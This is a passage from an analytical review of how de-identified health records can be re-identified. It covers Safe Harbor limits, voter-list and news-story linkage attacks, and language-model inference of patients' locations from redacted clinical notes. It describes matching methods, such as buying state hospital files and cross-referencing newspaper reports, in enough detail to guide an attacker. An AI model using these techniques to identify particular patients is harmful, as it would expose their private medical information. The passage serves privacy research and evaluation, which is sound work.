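The share of unique residents also understates how often an attacker can identify someone. In the area of 370,000, people who share a full birth date and sex form groups of six or seven on average. An attacker with a complete register who picks at random from the right group will be correct about 15% of the time, although only 0.15% of residents are unique. With the birth year instead of the full date, in the area of 20,000, random picks would succeed a little less than 1% of the time. Nobody there is unique by this calculation, but an attacker with some further clue to the person could improve on those odds.

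### Where the even spread fails

Real populations are unevenly distributed, so the formula errs in both directions. With a full birth date, it predicts that 85% of people in an average ZIP area are unique, while Golle found 63%. The prediction is too high mainly because most people live in ZIP areas with more residents than average. With less exact dates, the formula's predictions are too low. It predicts 0.7% unique with birth month and year, while Golle found 4.2%, and almost nobody with birth year alone, while Golle found 0.2%. The formula misses people who live in very small places or belong to small groups in larger ones.

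Many of the people who can still be singled out are old. Golle found that the risk is fairly level up to the age of 50 and then rises quickly. County, sex and full birth date place 43.6% of the whole population in groups of five or fewer, compared with 63% of people over 60. Safe Harbor puts everyone over 89 into a single group, but this does not protect a man of 88, because an area of 20,000 people will have far fewer than 128 men his age.

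Rural residents are also exposed. By Sweeney's count, county, sex and birth date probably single out 75% of people in Wyoming and 73% in South Dakota, but nobody in Connecticut or Delaware. Her threshold exaggerates both extremes, but the contrast is real. Counties in her data ranged from 52 residents to nearly nine million, so limiting geography to the county doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection. The three-digit rule at least sets a minimum population.

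Members of small minorities may be identifiable without a birth date. Sweeney found that ZIP code 60140, in Hampshire, Illinois, had two Black women, and that another Illinois ZIP code had four Asian families. Which ages are unusual depends on the place. In one Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community, fewer than a dozen residents were under 65, so younger patients would stand out there. In college towns, young adults are harder to single out. A 19-year-old woman in ZIP code 77840, in College Station, Texas, shared her age, sex and ZIP code with 3,744 others in Golle's data. Most people share their age and sex with fewer people than that in their whole county.

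### Risks by state and the price of a voter list

Safe Harbor lets race stay in a record, so estimates based only on age, sex and place leave out a common field. Benitez and Malin include race in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, which uses the 2000 census to model two kinds of release in every state. The Safe Harbor record has birth year, sex, race and state. The limited data set adds county and full birth date.

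Including race in the records can remove much of the protection that county-level geography provides. Benitez and Malin give the example of a county with 200 Asian men aged 24. With full birth dates, about 116 of them would be unique, however many other people live in the county.

They first assumed the attacker had a complete register of the population, and report that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's residents could then be uniquely re-identified under Safe Harbor, and between 10% and 60% in a limited data set. The lower bound for Safe Harbor can't be exact, because they give 0.0003% for Ohio. In Ohio's limited data set, 18.7% of residents were unique and 59.7% were in a group of five or fewer.

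Both models leave out ZIP codes, which many real files include. The true risks for such files would be higher, and probably much higher for the limited data set.

Benitez and Malin then replaced the complete register with the voter lists an attacker could actually get. In the autumn of 2008 they asked each state's election office what its list contained and what it cost. Texas's list included every field in the modelled limited data set, so it was as useful for matching as the full register. Ohio's gave only county and birth year. With the same medical data, the unique share in Ohio's limited data set fell from 18.7% to 0.002% when the attacker had only that list.

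They compared costs by dividing the price of each list by the expected number of correct matches, counting a random pick from a group of two as half a match.

| State | Release | Expected correct matches | Cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Limited data set | 3,159,764 | $0 |
| New Hampshire | Limited data set | 10 | $827 |
| North Carolina | Safe Harbor | 1,431 | $0 |
| West Virginia | Safe Harbor | 1 | $17,000 |

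These totals overstate an attacker's likely success because they are based on the assumptions that the medical file covers the entire state and that every patient is on the voter list, which was far from true in Cambridge. An attacker with one hospital's file would pay the same for the list and get fewer matches from it. Still, the differences between states are too large for those assumptions to explain.

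HHS concludes that sharing data may be riskier where voter lists are free than where they are expensive. That is reasonable for voter lists, but a high price deters someone who wants to identify many patients much more than someone who wants one particular person's record and may already know their birthday. The prices are also from 2008, and a hospital can't take back a file it has shared when a state changes its policy.

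### The estimate of 4 in 10,000

HHS gives 0.04%, or 4 in 10,000, as the estimated share of US residents who are unique on birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code. People who defend Safe Harbor, including Barth-Jones, often cite this figure more broadly as the risk that Safe Harbor leaves. The HHS footnote leads to testimony by Sweeney on 23 August 2007, not to a published study. According to that day's agenda, she was scheduled to speak for half an hour on de-identification to NCVHS, the committee that advises HHS on health data.

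The 0.04% figure is hard to reconcile with Sweeney's earlier work. Her 2000 paper gives 0.04% for birth year, sex and five-digit ZIP code, and 0.00004%, a thousand times less, when county replaces ZIP code. Counties then averaged about 79,000 people, and three-digit ZIP areas are typically much larger, so her method should give a three-digit figure closer to the county one. Someone may have carried over the five-digit result, or the testimony may have used a separate calculation. Either way, 0.04% looks too high for birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code, but it is probably a safe upper limit.

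The 4 in 10,000 figure covers only age, sex and place, so it is not an upper limit on the risk of a Safe Harbor file, which nearly always has more than three useful fields. Results from actual attacks are mixed but consistent with this. Barth-Jones counts two people correctly identified out of about 128,000 in two attacks on HIPAA-compliant data. One of those attacks matched on three-digit ZIP code, birth year, sex, marital status and Hispanic ethnicity. Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues were far more successful with environmental health data that had fields beyond the demographic ones. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a record that also describes a specific event, such as a bus crash.

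### Two coarse places can make a small one

*N* in the formula is the number of people who fit every place in the record. Two large areas may share only a small overlap, as Wyoming and three-digit area 834 do in Cook's example. People who share a sex and birth year form groups that average about 1,280 in the whole of 834 but only three among the 500 residents on the Wyoming side, where about 4% of residents are unique by the formula. Cook estimates that the day and month of birth alone, if leaked, would single out about a quarter of the 500.

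Sweeney found three five-digit codes that also straddle a border, including 42223 at Fort Campbell, on the line between Kentucky and Tennessee. When any two maps divide a state along different boundaries, an area on one can straddle areas on the other in the same way. She examined an Illinois hospital file that recorded each patient's ZIP code, county, planning area and health service area, along with a number for the hospital. Someone who coarsened only the ZIP code in such a file might not notice that the other fields together restore much of the detail.

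In a clinical note, the second place is often the hospital. Calder's entry gives 013, which leaves about 535 women of her birth year if ages are evenly spread. It also gives the hospital as "PVH". If an attacker works out which hospital that is, and most of its patients come from a third of the area, the likely candidates drop to fewer than 200. This improves the attacker's odds but doesn't rule out the other women, since people travel for care.

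The remedy is to count the people in the overlap before releasing the fields together. This also applies across separate releases. HHS describes an expert who prepares one version of a file with detailed places and five-year age ranges, and another with two-digit ZIP codes and ages in days. Each version may be safe by itself, but the expert has to make sure that nobody can merge them.

Data holders can also remove other details to keep finer geography, as Massachusetts does with its insurance claims data. According to the *MA APCD CY2024 De Identification Summary* from CHIA, the state's health information agency, the release keeps some five-digit ZIP codes, birth month and year, and dates of service, all of which Safe Harbor forbids. It drops race, ethnicity, marital status, family size, ZIP codes outside Massachusetts and the names of more distant states. It also drops diagnosis codes that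 point to trauma or public emergencies, which a newspaper might have reported.

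## Linkage through diagnoses, accidents and other known events

In the smallest three-digit ZIP area that Safe Harbor permits, about 128 people share a given sex and birth year, which gives each of them reasonable anonymity. But a medical record also includes diagnoses, and a single unusual one can narrow the group to one person.

### One rare diagnosis in a group of 128

Suppose a patient in such a group has a condition that affects one person in 2,000, and that one person's having it makes no difference to anyone else's chances. The expected number of cases among the other 127 people is 127/2,000, or 0.064. The chance that none of them has it is

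> (1 − 1/2,000)^127 ≈ e^(−0.064) ≈ 0.94.

So the patient is alone about 94% of the time. This is the uniqueness formula again, with a disease in place of a birthday.

Coarser geography reduces the risk of identification only slowly. About 535 women in area 013 share Ruth Calder's birth year. If sarcoidosis affects one in 2,000 of them, there is about a 77% chance that she is the only one with it. In an area of 370,000 people, the chance is still 31%. She could rely on others sharing her diagnosis only in something like a whole state. Among seven million people, about 22 other women born in her year would have the disease. A combination of common conditions can also single a person out. Two unrelated conditions that each affect 2% of people occur together in one person in 2,500.

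An attacker can't identify anyone from these figures alone. As HHS notes in its guidance, the attacker also needs a named source to match a distinctive record to. An attacker who doesn't know who has sarcoidosis can see that Calder's record is unusual but not that it is hers. A series of blood pressure readings may be unique to one patient, but few people outside the hospital could see those readings beside a name.

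An outsider is more likely to know a patient's diagnosis than their blood pressure, but less likely to know it than their birth date. Relatives and colleagues often know diagnoses, and Sweeney and colleagues point to marketing lists that give people's names, addresses and diseases. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, class diagnosis, admission date, length of stay and treating doctor as risky quasi-identifiers, along with birth date, sex and ZIP code. Accidents are even easier for an attacker to link to a patient, because newspapers report them with the victim's name.

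### Matching news stories to hospital stays

In 2011 Washington State's hospitals recorded 648,384 inpatient stays, and the state sold a file of them for $50. The file had no names, but it had 88 fields for each stay, including five-digit ZIP code, age in years and months, hospital, month of discharge, length of stay and diagnoses. Sweeney bought a copy and searched a newspaper archive for stories from the same year about people in hospital. The stories covered 90 people, of whom 51 had been in vehicle crashes and 12 had been assaulted. Nine had gone to hospitals in other states, which left 81 to look for in the file.

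A typical story gave a name, age, home town, hospital and cause of injury. Sweeney looked people up in online public records to find their birth dates and ZIP codes. She converted each cause of injury into the first characters of the matching diagnosis codes, such as E81 for many vehicle accidents. She used the discharge month and length of stay to work out when each patient in the file could have arrived. A program then searched for hospital records that matched the story on every available detail. If it found none, it tried again without one or two details.

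Exactly one record matched for 35 of the 81 people (43%). Two records matched for ten people, three or more for eleven, and none for the other 25. Knowing that a person had been in a crash ruled out most records, because only about one stay in 124 had a vehicle accident code. About a third of the 35 matched records also contained something the newspaper hadn't printed and the patient might have wanted to keep private, such as a venereal disease or drug dependency.

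A news reporter chose 14 of the 35 matched patients to telephone and reached eight, and all eight matches were correct. Sweeney overstates this result in her summary by stating that a third party verified all the matches. The true share of correct matches is probably high, but the calls do not establish that it is 100%. Even if only 25 of the 35 were correct, eight chosen at random would all be correct about one time in twenty, and the reporter did not choose at random. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020) make the opposite mistake in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*. They list the result as 8 verified out of 35, or 23%, which counts the 27 patients the reporter did not reach as wrong matches.

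### Maine and Vermont, before and after Safe Harbor

Washington's file was more detailed than Safe Harbor allows, and officials elsewhere could argue that giving ages in months made it unusually easy to attack. In *Risks to Patient Privacy* (2018), Yoo, Thaler and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in two states that published less detail. Maine sold a file for $1,125 that gave age in years, home town and quarter of admission. Vermont posted its emergency visit records online for free, with ages and ZIP codes grouped. The team also made a stricter version of each file to imitate Safe Harbor.

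| State and file | People named in the news | Unique matches | Unique matches in the Safe Harbor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 648,384 inpatient stays | 81 | 35 (43%) | not tested |
| Maine, 105,808 inpatient stays | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Vermont, 268,984 emergency visits | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

The Vermont results show most clearly that clinical content works as a quasi-identifier. Only two of the 47 people matched a single record on age group, sex, ZIP group, hospital and quarter. When the team also read the diagnoses and discharge details of the candidate records, the number rose to 16. In the Safe Harbor version, everyone had at least seven candidates on the non-clinical fields, but reading the diagnoses narrowed the candidates to one for five people.

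These counts are approximate for several reasons. Yoo and colleagues contacted no patients, and they assumed that their matches were as reliable as Washington's, although they had less detail to match on. Their breakdown of the Maine matches adds up to 61, not 69. The stricter Maine file didn't fully meet Safe Harbor, because it kept codes for seven cities with more than 20,000 residents, and the rule makes that exception only for three-digit ZIP areas. Both stricter files kept the hospital, which gives some indication of where a patient lives. However, the team did not examine anyone with more than 200 candidates, so it may have missed some matches.

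Even so, the fall from 69 to 8 in Maine is large. Removing small towns and quarters protected most people in the sample, though not all.

### Whom the newspapers leave out

The percentages in the table are shares of the people newspapers had named, not of all patients. Sweeney's 35 matches came from a file of 648,384 stays, or about one stay in 18,500, so newspapers are a poor tool for putting names to a whole file.

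The higher percentages are more relevant when someone is looking for one particular person. Calder's crash is the kind of event that local papers report. A woman who went into hospital with gallstones will not be in the paper, but her employer may know the dates of her sick leave, and a creditor may have been told that her illness delayed a payment. Oram imagines a parent in a custody dispute searching for the other parent's records. Such people may know more about a patient than a reporter does, or much less, and nobody has measured how often they could find the right record. News stories also tend to cover injuries, which have distinctive codes for their causes, whereas an ordinary illness usually gives an attacker less information to search with.

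More detailed diagnosis codes may make matching easier in future. Yoo and colleagues note that the codes in their files did not distinguish a left leg from a right one, but the newer edition does.

### Room counts and air samples

An attacker can use any field, medical or not, that also appears with a name in another source. Sweeney and colleagues tested this on data from a study of pollution in 50 Californian homes. Ten were in the rural town of Bolinas and 40 were in Atchison Village and Liberty Village, two housing developments in Richmond. Two team members acted as attackers without access to the names, and the rest held the names and scored the attempts.

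The file had no ZIP codes, so the attackers first had to work out which community each record came from. A published table of outdoor air measurements showed that the pollutant fluoranthene was within a certain range at 33 Richmond homes and mostly undetectable in Bolinas. Using this table and the published demographics, they picked out all ten Bolinas records correctly. They then separated the two Richmond developments, leaving one record uncertain, because residents of one mostly owned their homes and residents of the other rented.

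For $35, the attackers bought the Atchison Village property tax register, which gave the number of rooms and the floor area of 450 homes. They used a commercial data broker to find the adults who had lived there, and compared their birth year, sex, ethnicity and the period when they had moved in with the study records. Eleven of the 32 records each matched only one named person, and eight of those names were correct. When the scorers replaced exact birth years with ranges of 10 or 20 years, the number of correct unique matches fell to one.

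The attack failed in the other two places. Liberty Village had only three home designs, and about three-quarters of its units changed occupants during the study year. In Bolinas the houses varied more, but the attackers had to use housing details from about ten years after the study. The success rate was therefore 16% across all 50 homes, compared with the 25% that people usually quote for Atchison Village alone.

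The attackers also knew that the records came from three communities with about 3,000 adults in total, far below the 20,000 people that Safe Harbor requires of a ZIP area. Attackers outside a study could have similar knowledge. Sweeney and colleagues point out that a small rural hospital that releases its own file reveals roughly where its patients live, even if it deletes every ZIP code.

### Diagnosis codes and incomplete files

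A patient's full list of diagnoses is far more distinctive than any one of them. Loukides, Denny and Malin (2010), in *The Disclosure of Diagnosis Codes Can Breach Research Participants' Privacy*, compared about 2,800 patients in a genetic study at Vanderbilt University with a population of 1.2 million patients. More than 96% of the 2,800 had a set of diagnosis codes that nobody else in the population had. To identify a patient from these codes, an attacker needs a copy of them with the patient's name attached, which a hospital employee might have but a stranger would not. The 96% measures how distinctive the codes are, and the risk to any patient depends on who can see a named copy.

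Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) built a statistical model that estimates the chance that a particular combination of values occurs only once in the whole population. The model learns from a sample how common each value is and which values tend to occur together. They used it to answer data holders who sometimes argue that a file is safe because it covers only a sample of the population, so a unique record may still have a double outside it. In *Anonymous Until It Isn't*, the newsletter writer zachevans repeats the usually quoted result that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans correctly in any dataset.

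That figure is for an attacker who already has correct values for all 15 of the target's attributes, so it doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed. The method matters more than the figure because it lets an attacker judge which matches to trust without a complete register of the population.

### The evidence that attacks usually fail

Published attacks are a poor guide to how well de-identification works, because most targeted data that nobody had de-identified properly. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 attacks, six of them on health data. The average success rate for health data was 34%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 74%. The average is also not very meaningful, since it combines an attack in which an expert witness identified 18 of 20 cancer patients with one that matched only Governor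 Weld among 135,000 people.

Only one of the six attacks on health data involved records that met a recognised standard. HHS commissioned that attack to test Safe Harbor. According to Branson and colleagues, the testers compared 15,000 admission records from a regional hospital with a marketing dataset of 30,000 records. They found 20 apparent matches, of which two were correct (0.013% of the hospital records).

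Sweeney has criticized tests that try only the link the rule was meant to block. That criticism applies here because the testers matched on demographic fields and did not try diagnoses or news reports. The test is still good evidence that a stranger with a consumer list will identify very few people in a Safe Harbor file, but it provides no evidence about whether a neighbour who has read about a bus crash could identify a patient.

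El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed in *Correction* that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four reviewers did paid consulting on de-identification.

A later test is more relevant to narrative records. Drug companies must publish reports of their clinical trials in Europe and Canada, and these can include patients' medical histories and accounts of what went wrong. Branson and colleagues had an outside team try to identify patients in one such report, on an eye drop for diabetic patients after cataract surgery. Privacy Analytics had already blurred or removed details until the estimated risk of identification was at most 9%. The team spent 145 hours searching social media, death records and other sources for the 500 American patients, and found six possible names, all with low confidence. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single report,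 and nobody checked the six names or measured how useful the report still was to researchers.

There is still very little evidence of this kind. Behre and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024 and found so few attacks on patient data that they had to include other kinds of data. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* adds that none of the six health attacks in El Emam's review involved clinical text. The shortage could mean that attacks rarely work, or that few people try or publish them. El Emam and colleagues suggest that journals have little interest in failed attacks and that malicious attackers have no reason to publicise their successes. Yoo and colleagues point out that many data use agreements prohibit re-identification, which prevents honest recipients from testing the data and reporting weaknesses.

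### How false matches arise

In the HHS test, 18 of the 20 apparent matches were wrong, while the reporter in Washington found no errors among eight. Much of the difference probably comes from what the attackers knew at the start. Washington's file covered virtually every hospital stay in the state, and newspapers had reported that the people were in hospital, so their records were very likely to be in the file. The HHS testers had no such assurance about the people on a marketing list, and any record that fit someone who was never a patient belonged to someone else.

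In the Maine study, 47 people matched exactly one record on age, sex, town, hospital and quarter. The team then compared the injuries reported in the news with the diagnoses and rejected 21 of those matches (45%), leaving 26. Many of the people in the stories had probably gone home from the emergency department without being admitted. The inpatient file then had no record of their accident, but it might well have one for another person of the same age and sex from the same town. Clinical details therefore help an attacker both narrow the candidates and detect wrong matches.

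False matches also arise when the record's true owner is missing from the list of names, as Barth-Jones argued about the Cambridge voters. El Emam and colleagues add that they can result from hospital errors, such as swapping two digits of a ZIP code, or from the attacker using information from a different year than the records.

Suspected matches are more likely to be correct when the geography is precise. Branson and colleagues cite a British test on a survey of household spending in which 2 of 20 suspected matches were correct. When the testers knew more precisely where people lived, 18 of 42 were correct. Coarsening therefore protects people by making an attacker's guesses both fewer and less reliable.

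A wrong match can still do harm. An employer who believes that a record of drug dependency belongs to a job applicant may reject the applicant, even if the record is someone else's.

### Why k-anonymity becomes impractical with many fields

Making a file k-anonymous is harder when diagnoses and accidents are treated as quasi-identifiers, because each added field multiplies the number of possible combinations while the number of patients stays the same.

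If a hospital has 10,000 patients and every field has five equally common values, three fields make 125 combinations, with an average of 80 patients in each. Six fields make 15,625 combinations, more than the number of patients. Ten fields make nearly ten million, and almost every patient is unique. Real values are less evenly spread and tend to go together, so uniqueness rises more slowly in practice, but it still rises as fields are added. In Maine's file, 54% of records were unique on just age, sex, town, hospital and quarter, and 34% were unique without the quarter.

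Those five fields include no medical information. Vermont's file had room for 20 diagnoses per visit, drawn from more than 15,000 codes. Loukides and colleagues tested the usual protections on the Vanderbilt data. Merging codes into broader categories made little difference, and to prevent re-identification they would have had to suppress more than 99% of the three-digit codes. That would make the file safe to release but useful to few researchers.

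No attacker knows everything in a record, so the hospital could assume that an outsider knows at most three details about a patient and make sure that at least *k* patients share every set of three. But a record with 40 details contains 9,880 sets of three, and the hospital would have to check them all for every patient. If fewer than *k* patients share a detail, every set that includes it fails this requirement.

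Free text has the same problem. Calder's scrubbed note mentions her job, two fractures, the bus, the ice, sarcoidosis, a trip to Anchorage, a clinic and a doctor. A version vague enough to match two other patients might read "woman in her sixties, injured in a road accident". That would be useless for studying sarcoidosis or for teaching a language model how doctors describe a broken wrist.

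## What language models infer about patients from redacted notes

An attacker who holds redacted notes can use a language model to find identifiers the scrubber may have missed and to analyze the details it rightly left in, which may reveal more than they seem to.

Ruth Calder's scrubbed note still contains the hospital abbreviation "PVH", an identifier the scrubber missed. The note also mentions ice on the road, from which a reader can infer that the accident happened in winter. A better scrubber would remove the abbreviation but not the ice, because lists of identifiers don't include road conditions. Studies of re-identification often report a single success rate that covers both kinds of clue, which makes the rate hard to interpret.

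### Identifiers the scrubber missed

Even good de-identification tools miss some identifying words. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested nine tools on 3,650 records, mainly radiology and pathology reports, from a British hospital group. Clinicians had marked 17,496 identifying words in the records. Microsoft's Azure service did best overall, finding 95% of them and missing about 875, an average of about one for every four records.

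Few of those leftover words can have been patients' names, because only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to patients and the rest belonged to staff. Another 27% of the identifying words were in a mixed category that included professional details and the names of hospitals and their units, and these hospital and unit names hint at where a patient lives.

Local formats cause many of the misses. As supplied, one of the tools, AnonCAT, found only 24% of phone numbers because it did not recognise the hospital's internal extensions and pager numbers. After further training on local examples, it found 99% of them, but the share of names it found fell from 98% to 79%. Aghakasiri and colleagues saw a similar problem when they moved a tool between collections. The language model Llama 3.3 missed 0.9% of identifying words in their Alberta referral letters, which they had used to refine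 its prompt, and 6% in discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, where they used an adapted prompt.

A tool can also have high overall recall but do poorly on place names. In the Texas cancer notes that Palacios and colleagues studied, 72% of the marked identifiers were dates, which are easy to find, so a tool could miss a large share of the place names and still have an overall recall above 90%.

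An attacker can run the same kind of software as the hospital, so a model that finds "TCH" when a hospital tells it to look for abbreviations will also find it in notes the hospital has already released.

### Predicting a patient's borough

The most direct evidence on inferred details comes from New York. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, collected 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, the hospital system where several of them had built NYUTron. They redacted the notes with Philter, a widely used scrubber that relies mostly on rules. They then trained models to predict six things about each note or its patient:

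| Detail | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Sex | 2 |
| Borough, or outside the city | 6 |
| Year of the note | 10 |
| Month of the note | 12 |
| Income of the home ZIP code, above or below the median | 2 |
| Insurance, public or private | 2 |

The team trained a separate copy of BERT for each of the six predictions. BERT is a language model from 2018 with 110 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The team used 80% of the patients for training and tested the models on about 17,000 others. All six did better than random guessing, even when trained on only 1,000 examples.

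Jiang and colleagues report the borough results as AUC (area under the curve). The AUC for the Bronx, for example, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen Bronx patient a higher score for living there than it gives a randomly chosen patient from elsewhere. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect model gives 100%. An AUC of 78% does not mean that the model names the right borough for 78% of notes. The published figures are weighted averages over the six areas.

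The model reached an AUC of 58.6% from the diagnosis alone, 78.4% from the redacted notes, and 82.8% from the original notes, which still contained names and addresses. Redaction therefore removed only about a seventh of the model's advantage over random guessing, which has an AUC of 50%.

A diagnosis can hint at which borough a patient lives in, because neighbourhoods differ in their residents' age, wealth and health. Across the city's ZIP codes, the share of the hospital's patients on government insurance ranged from about 6% to 88%. Other details can hint at it too, as in Jiang and colleagues' example of a pregnant patient who loves dressage, who a reader might guess lives in a wealthy area.

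They conclude that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. The borough test only weakly supports this. A patient's name poses the greatest re-identification risk in an original note, but it helps little in predicting a borough, so removing it hardly changes the AUC. The 82.8% is also lower than one might expect for text that can include an address. Many notes probably don't give one, and BERT can process only 512 word-pieces at a time.

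The 78.4% also does not come purely from inference, because Philter misses some identifiers, and the study does not report how many remained in these notes. NYU Langone has three main locations, so a leftover clinic name could indicate the borough. The diagnosis-only result is the cleanest evidence of inference because a diagnosis contains no leftover names, but it is only 8.6 points better than guessing.

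The borough is also a weak test of whether a model can undo coarsened geography, because three-digit ZIP codes in New York mostly follow borough lines, with 104 covering the Bronx and 112 covering Brooklyn. Safe Harbor lets a hospital publish those digits, along with the patient's sex, the year of the note and the type of insurance. The sex model was right more than 99.7% of the time, but a note that opens "61-year-old woman" makes that easy. Of the six details, the rule withholds only the month and whatever the income level reveals about the five-digit ZIP code. Inferring a town or a five-digit ZIP code from a redacted note would do more to undo coarsening, but this study did not test for that.

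### From six predictions to a name

Jiang and colleagues next used the predictions to look for individual patients. For each detail, the simulated attacker keeps the model's top one, two or three predictions and discards everyone on a patient list who doesn't match. The attacker then picks one of the remaining people at random. Keeping more predictions makes the right patient more likely to remain in the group, but it also makes the group larger.

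The chance of naming the right patient is the chance that the group contains them multiplied by the chance of picking them from it. The team calculated the chance that the group contains the patient by multiplying the success rates of the six models, which assumes their errors are unrelated. They tried every possible number of guesses for each detail, and the best combination gave a re-identification rate of 0.34%, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guesses the most common values. Among 17,000 patients, those rates mean about 58 correct names and one or two, respectively.

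The simulated attacker has a complete list of the hospital's patients, with the month and year of each note and the patient's type of insurance. An insurer, a billing clerk, or someone who had stolen the list might have this information, but a voter list doesn't include note dates or insurance types.

The study uses the month and year of the note in place of the birth date, so that the six details resemble Sweeney's ZIP code, birth date and sex. They are a poor substitute, because a note like Calder's can contain clues to the season of a visit but not to the day and month of birth, which do most to make people unique.

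The rate also depends heavily on the length of the list. The six details have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations. Suppose the models never made a mistake. If *n* people on the list share a combination, the attacker picks the right one with probability 1/*n*, and so makes one correct pick on average over all *n* of them. The expected number of correct picks cannot exceed the number of combinations. For a list of *N* people, the share correctly named is therefore at most

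> 5,760 / *N*.

Perfect predictions could achieve at most 3.4% for a list of all 170,283 patients, so 0.34% would be a tenth of that limit. The limit is 58% for a small hospital with 10,000 patients, and 0.002%, or 5,760 people, for the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless apply their 0.34% risk to those 278 million people and warn that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 of them. No attacker could expose that many by matching six such details against one national list. The figure makes sense only if the attacker has a separate patient list for every hospital system, equivalent to about 1,600 lists as long as NYU Langone's. It is more reasonable to apply the 0.34% to a single hospital of similar size.

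The authors describe 0.34% as a conservative lower bound, and the attack was weak in some ways. It used a small, old model and six broad categories, and it ignored everything else in the note. An attacker who could also search for Calder's sarcoidosis or her bus crash would do much better than a random pick. But the assumptions about the patient list favor the attacker, and we can't predict how far the two kinds of error offset each other. The study is good evidence that redacted notes contain usable clues, but it gives a poor estimate of how many patients someone could name from them.

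*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to report such risks that makes the assumptions explicit. An auditor takes documents whose subjects are known and has a simulated attacker rank the candidates for each one. The auditor then finds the cut-off rank that includes the right person 90% of the time. Applying that cut-off to a new document gives a shortlist with at least a 90% chance of containing its subject. A shorter list means a higher risk, and a list of three people would be alarming. The guarantee covers only the attacker, the type of document and the pool of candidates in the audit, and it weakens if the right person may be missing from the pool. By this standard, a rate such as 0.34% is incomplete if reported without those assumptions.

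### An earlier test on heart failure patients

*DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) had already scored scrubbers by attacking their output. It used notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York. The researchers trained one small language model to turn each redacted note into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each patient's profile, so that matching notes and profiles had similar numbers. To identify a new note, the system chose the profile whose numbers best matched the note's.

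The system matched about 90% of notes when nothing was redacted. It matched about 40% after the strongest of three scrubbers masked 5% of the text. With more than 20% masked, it still matched 9% from a database of several thousand patients.

The 9% is far above chance, but Morris and colleagues had chosen notes that were unusually easy to identify. When they took the first note for each patient, the system matched only 5% of the notes to the right patient. They then selected notes that contained many of the details in the patient's profile and let the model read more of each note, which raised its accuracy on the training notes to 90%. The attacker also had the patients' profiles, which could include a record number, a birth date and a street address, and thousands of other notes that the same scrubber had processed.

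About half of the correct matches in heavily masked notes relied on quasi-identifiers. In one case the system identified a patient from age, sex and city, because nobody else in the database shared all three. Safe Harbor permits age and sex but forbids city, so even this match depended partly on the scrubber having missed the city.

The system also matched between 10% and 30% of lightly masked notes to the wrong patient, even though about half of the mismatched notes still contained an obvious identifier such as a record number or an address. A person or a better model may therefore easily match a note that one attacking model fails to match.

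### The evidence that redacted text is safe

A German-led group reached a much more reassuring conclusion in autumn 2026. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detection programs on each document and replaced every identifier any of them found. Maier (2026) summed up the result in a newsletter post of the same title: "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

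This is well supported for patients' names. In 400 German discharge letters, the combined detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person. They missed more of the other identifiers, and 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one identifier they should have replaced. The trade-off was that they also altered about 13% of the ordinary words.

The team then attacked its own output. One attack compared how often each replacement name appeared with how common real names are, and decoded none of them. Another tried to match each replacement name to a person by comparing the words around it with the words around each candidate's name in other documents. On the discharge letters, a trained version of this second attack ranked the right person first for 0.71% of 138 names, or about one name. Guessing among the 207 candidates would have been right 0.48% of the time.

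That last result is weak evidence of how well the protection works, because the attack succeeded for only 2.73% of names even before any redaction. More than half of the people appeared in only one letter, so there was no other letter to compare it with, and discharge letters use much the same words about everybody. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero figures reflect this collection of letters more than the protection.

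Their larger collection of office emails was a better test, because the same people appear in many messages. The simpler, untrained version of the attack was right 72% of the time on the original text and 0.93% of the time after redaction. Training raised accuracy on the redacted text to 3.94%, compared with 0.03% by chance. When the team replaced only words that at least two detectors had flagged, the number of unredacted names rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack became five times as successful. Maier concludes that the leak comes from identifiers that redaction missed.

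This seems right for the attacks the group tried, but none of them involved inferring where a patient lives and looking for a match in a register. The names in the discharge letters were also artificial, because another team had removed the real identifiers and Maier's group inserted new ones. The letters may therefore have lacked the kind of awkward local terms that caused trouble in Texas. Dates were deliberately left in, and an employer who knows when someone was off sick could use them to identify that person.

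The New York and German results are compatible once one compares what each attacker was trying to do.

| Study | The attacker's task | Candidates | Success on redacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Predict six details, then pick a patient who fits | The hospital system's full patient list | 0.34% |
| Morris and colleagues | Match a note to a patient's profile | Several thousand | 9% |
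| Maier and colleagues, letters | Work out whom a replaced name refers to | 207 | 0.71% |
| Maier and colleagues, emails | Work out whom a replaced name refers to | 3,697 | 3.94% |

A letter with no names in it can still suggest that its patient is an elderly woman from the Bronx. Maier's group shows that software can now remove nearly all names from some kinds of clinical text, an improvement on older scrubbers, but does not establish how much an attacker could learn from the remaining words.

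### Adding up the details that stay in

Some makers of de-identification software acknowledge this limit. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes an open engine for replacing identifiers in notes, states that the engine does not by itself prevent re-identification from the combinations of age, date and location that remain. The paper does not claim that the output is k-anonymous or meets Safe Harbor.

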